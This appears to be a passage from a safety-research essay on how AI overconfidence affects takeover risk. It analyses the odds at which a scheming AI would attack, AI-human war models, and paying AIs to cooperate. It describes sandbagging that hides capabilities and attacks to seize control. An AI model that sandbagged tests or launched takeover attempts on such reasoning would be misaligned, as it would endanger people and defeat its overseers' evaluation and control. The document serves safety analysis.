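An informed counterpart knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, so it cooperates only if it values cooperation above 0.7. An analyst who applied the equivalence assumption would therefore mistake the AI's error for goodwill. If the analyst settled on a value of 0.8, the AI would seem likely to cooperate until its chance of winning passed 0.8. But the real AI would attack as soon as its estimate passed 0.6, which might happen after it read its own test results or broke into a computer system it had thought was secure.

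Learning its true chance of winning could thus lead an underconfident AI to choose conflict, even though the same information stops an overconfident one. Before developers tell an AI this chance, they need good reason to think that it is below the AI's threshold for choosing conflict. If it isn't, they should first offer a better deal, which in this example means one the AI values above 0.7.

On programming tasks, AI models are overconfident more often than underconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found that models gave themselves at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of their predictions about tasks they had failed, and less than a 30% chance in 11% of their predictions about tasks they had completed.

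Training AIs to judge themselves more accurately would reduce both errors, but the effect on safety would be mixed. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an AI that knows when it will fail is more useful to an attacker. Overconfidence can also expose an AI that deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. Suppose it wants to score 45%, so it attempts half the questions, expecting to get 90% of those right. If it gets only 60% of those right, it will score 30%, and testers may notice that something is wrong.

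### Paying an AI that expects to win

Some researchers hope to prevent attacks by paying AIs to cooperate. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally would be very expensive. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half of the universe in return for peace, and at 70% it would want more than 70%. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, therefore proposes training AIs to care less about each extra dollar the more they have. Its main example is an AI with the utility function

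u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never rises above 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to this AI than $1,000.

Suppose that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, and that it believes people will pay what they promise with probability q. It will accept a payment of x dollars if

q × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p

Forethought calculates that an AI with p = 50% and q = 51% would cooperate for about $394, or a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. The same formula gives the price for other beliefs, in whole dollars.

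| AI's believed chance of winning | Price if it trusts the offer 51% | Price if it trusts the offer 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $89 | $41 |
| 50% | $394 | $82 |
| 70% | No payment is enough | $151 |

If developers knew that the AI's true chance of winning was 30% and assumed that the AI knew this too, they would offer too little. When the AI trusts them to keep the deal, they can make up for this mistake at little cost. Forethought recommends paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's confidence. But if the AI believed it had a 70% chance of winning and saw only a 51% chance that developers would keep the deal, it would refuse any sum.

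A larger offer can make up for the AI's overconfidence only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. If the AI is 90% confident that it will be paid, $400 is enough as long as it puts its chance of winning below about 88%. Offering $1,000 raises that threshold only to just under 90%, but increasing the AI's confidence in payment to 99% would raise it to about 97% with no extra money.

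Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs may be too sure of victory to accept a deal, and relies on making deals with weaker ones first. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also proposes early deals as a way to get help against more dangerous AIs built later. Forethought expects the weaker AIs to have doubts, because an apparent chance to rebel might be a test and other systems might be watching. These are good reasons for doubt, but an overconfident AI may not give them enough weight. In *Blind Spots*, the small models overrated themselves most, so an AI could be too confident to accept a deal long before it was strong enough to win.

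False beliefs could also make the training look more successful than it was. Forethought imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and knows that twice the resources will make twice as many. Training could make this AI averse to risking resources only by changing what it wants, giving it a false belief about what resources can do, or making it irrational. Forethought thinks training would most likely change what the AI wants, since an AI that was irrational or badly mistaken about resources would do poorly in the rest of its training.

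Developers might end up with an AI that accepts small payments only because it believes that nobody can turn more than $1,000 into paperclips. Forethought suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but this AI would pass the test. It would stop accepting small payments once it learned what larger sums could buy. An analyst who treated its error as a modest preference would have expected it to keep accepting them.

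### Disagreements about strength and promises nobody can trust

People can misjudge the odds as well. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war between states to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. The two sides dispute a pot of resources. War destroys some of it and the winner takes the rest, so there is normally a way to divide the pot that both sides prefer to fighting.

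Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. An AI with a 0.3 chance of winning can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the pot from fighting, and people can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The total is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to make a deal better than war for both sides. But if the AI believes its chance is 0.7 while people correctly put it at 0.3, both sides expect 0.56. No division can give each of them that much, so they fight. In this example, a deal is impossible whenever the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than 25 percentage points. If war were more destructive, a deal would be possible despite a larger gap. For example, if war destroyed half the pot, the same estimates would lead each side to expect only 0.35, and they could still agree.

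An error that both sides share does not cause a war in this model. If people also believed that the AI had a 0.7 chance of winning, they would settle for anything above 0.24. The AI would get more than its strength justified, but there would be peace. But people's errors can start a war with an AI that has made none. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so to treat their own victory as certain. They would expect 0.8 from a war, so they would refuse to concede the 0.24 that a well-informed AI could expect from fighting. An analyst would not find the cause of such a war in the AI's beliefs or values.

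Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and because AIs and humans have never fought a war from which to learn. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength. This makes an overconfident AI harder to correct, because it may think people are bluffing when they say it would lose. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans also control much of what an AI sees.

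One answer is evidence that people could not easily fake. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI skilled in AI research could judge how hard it would be for people to deceive it, and could run its own experiments to check. The argument is about whether an offer of payment is genuine, but an AI could use the same skills to assess what people told it about its chances.

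Goldstein treats untrustworthy promises as a separate cause of war, because they can lead to fighting even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose everybody knows that an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and, after an upgrade, a 90% chance next year. The AI and people divide a pot worth 1 each year, and a war this year would destroy a fifth of both years' pots and give the winner the rest. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, or 1.44 in total. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand 0.72 next year, leaving them 0.28. Even if it let them have this year's whole pot, they would end up with only 1.28. The AI could promise to demand less, but people would have no way to hold it to that, so they attack first.

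Better information would not prevent this war. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, which would reduce the shift in power, and measuring them better to deal with disagreements about strength.

A false belief can make a war worse after it begins. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. An AI with these payoffs should limit the fighting if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. If it wrongly expects them to wage total war, it will do so too, although it would have preferred restraint on both sides. An AI that correctly expected people to hold back would wage total war only if it preferred total war even against a restrained enemy.

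These predictions assume that the AI weighs its options. A reader of a forum post introducing *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane. If a dangerous AI behaved as erratically as Hägele and colleagues predict, it might attack without weighing its options, and neither a payment nor an accurate estimate of its chances of winning would reliably stop it.

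### Precautions when the AI's estimate may be wrong

Making cooperation more attractive can deter an overconfident AI from attacking unless it is almost certain it would win. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and from a successful attack. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends something similar for AIs that turn out to have unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy. If the AI in the first example valued cooperation at 0.95, it would not attack whether it put its chance of winning at 0.3 or 0.7, so developers would not need to know exactly how overconfident it was.

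Threats are less dependable, because an AI that expects to succeed gives little weight to what would happen if it failed. Suppose it still values cooperation at 0.6. If it believes its chance of success is 0.7, developers can deter it by making failure worse than −0.33. If it believes its chance is 0.95, they would have to make failure worse than −7.

An AI may attack at poor odds without being overconfident. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes AIs that attack knowing they will probably fail, because each fears that a more capable AI will act first. If an AI thinks a rival will almost certainly take everything, it might value cooperation at only 0.05, and a one-in-ten chance of victory would be enough to justify attacking. Accurate information about its own strength would not stop it, but evidence about the rival might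 if it had misjudged the rival.

Weakening an AI prevents takeovers even if the AI doesn't notice, but it may not prevent attacks. Suppose better security cuts the mistaken AI's true chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, while the AI still believes it is 0.7. All 100 of the mistaken AIs in the first table would still attack. Successful takeovers would fall by two-thirds, from about 30 to about ten, but failed attacks would rise from about 70 to about 90. Sotala warns that an AI that acts too early could kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over. The number of attacks that kill at least ten million people, Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, might therefore not fall unless the new security also limited the damage an AI could do before people stopped it.
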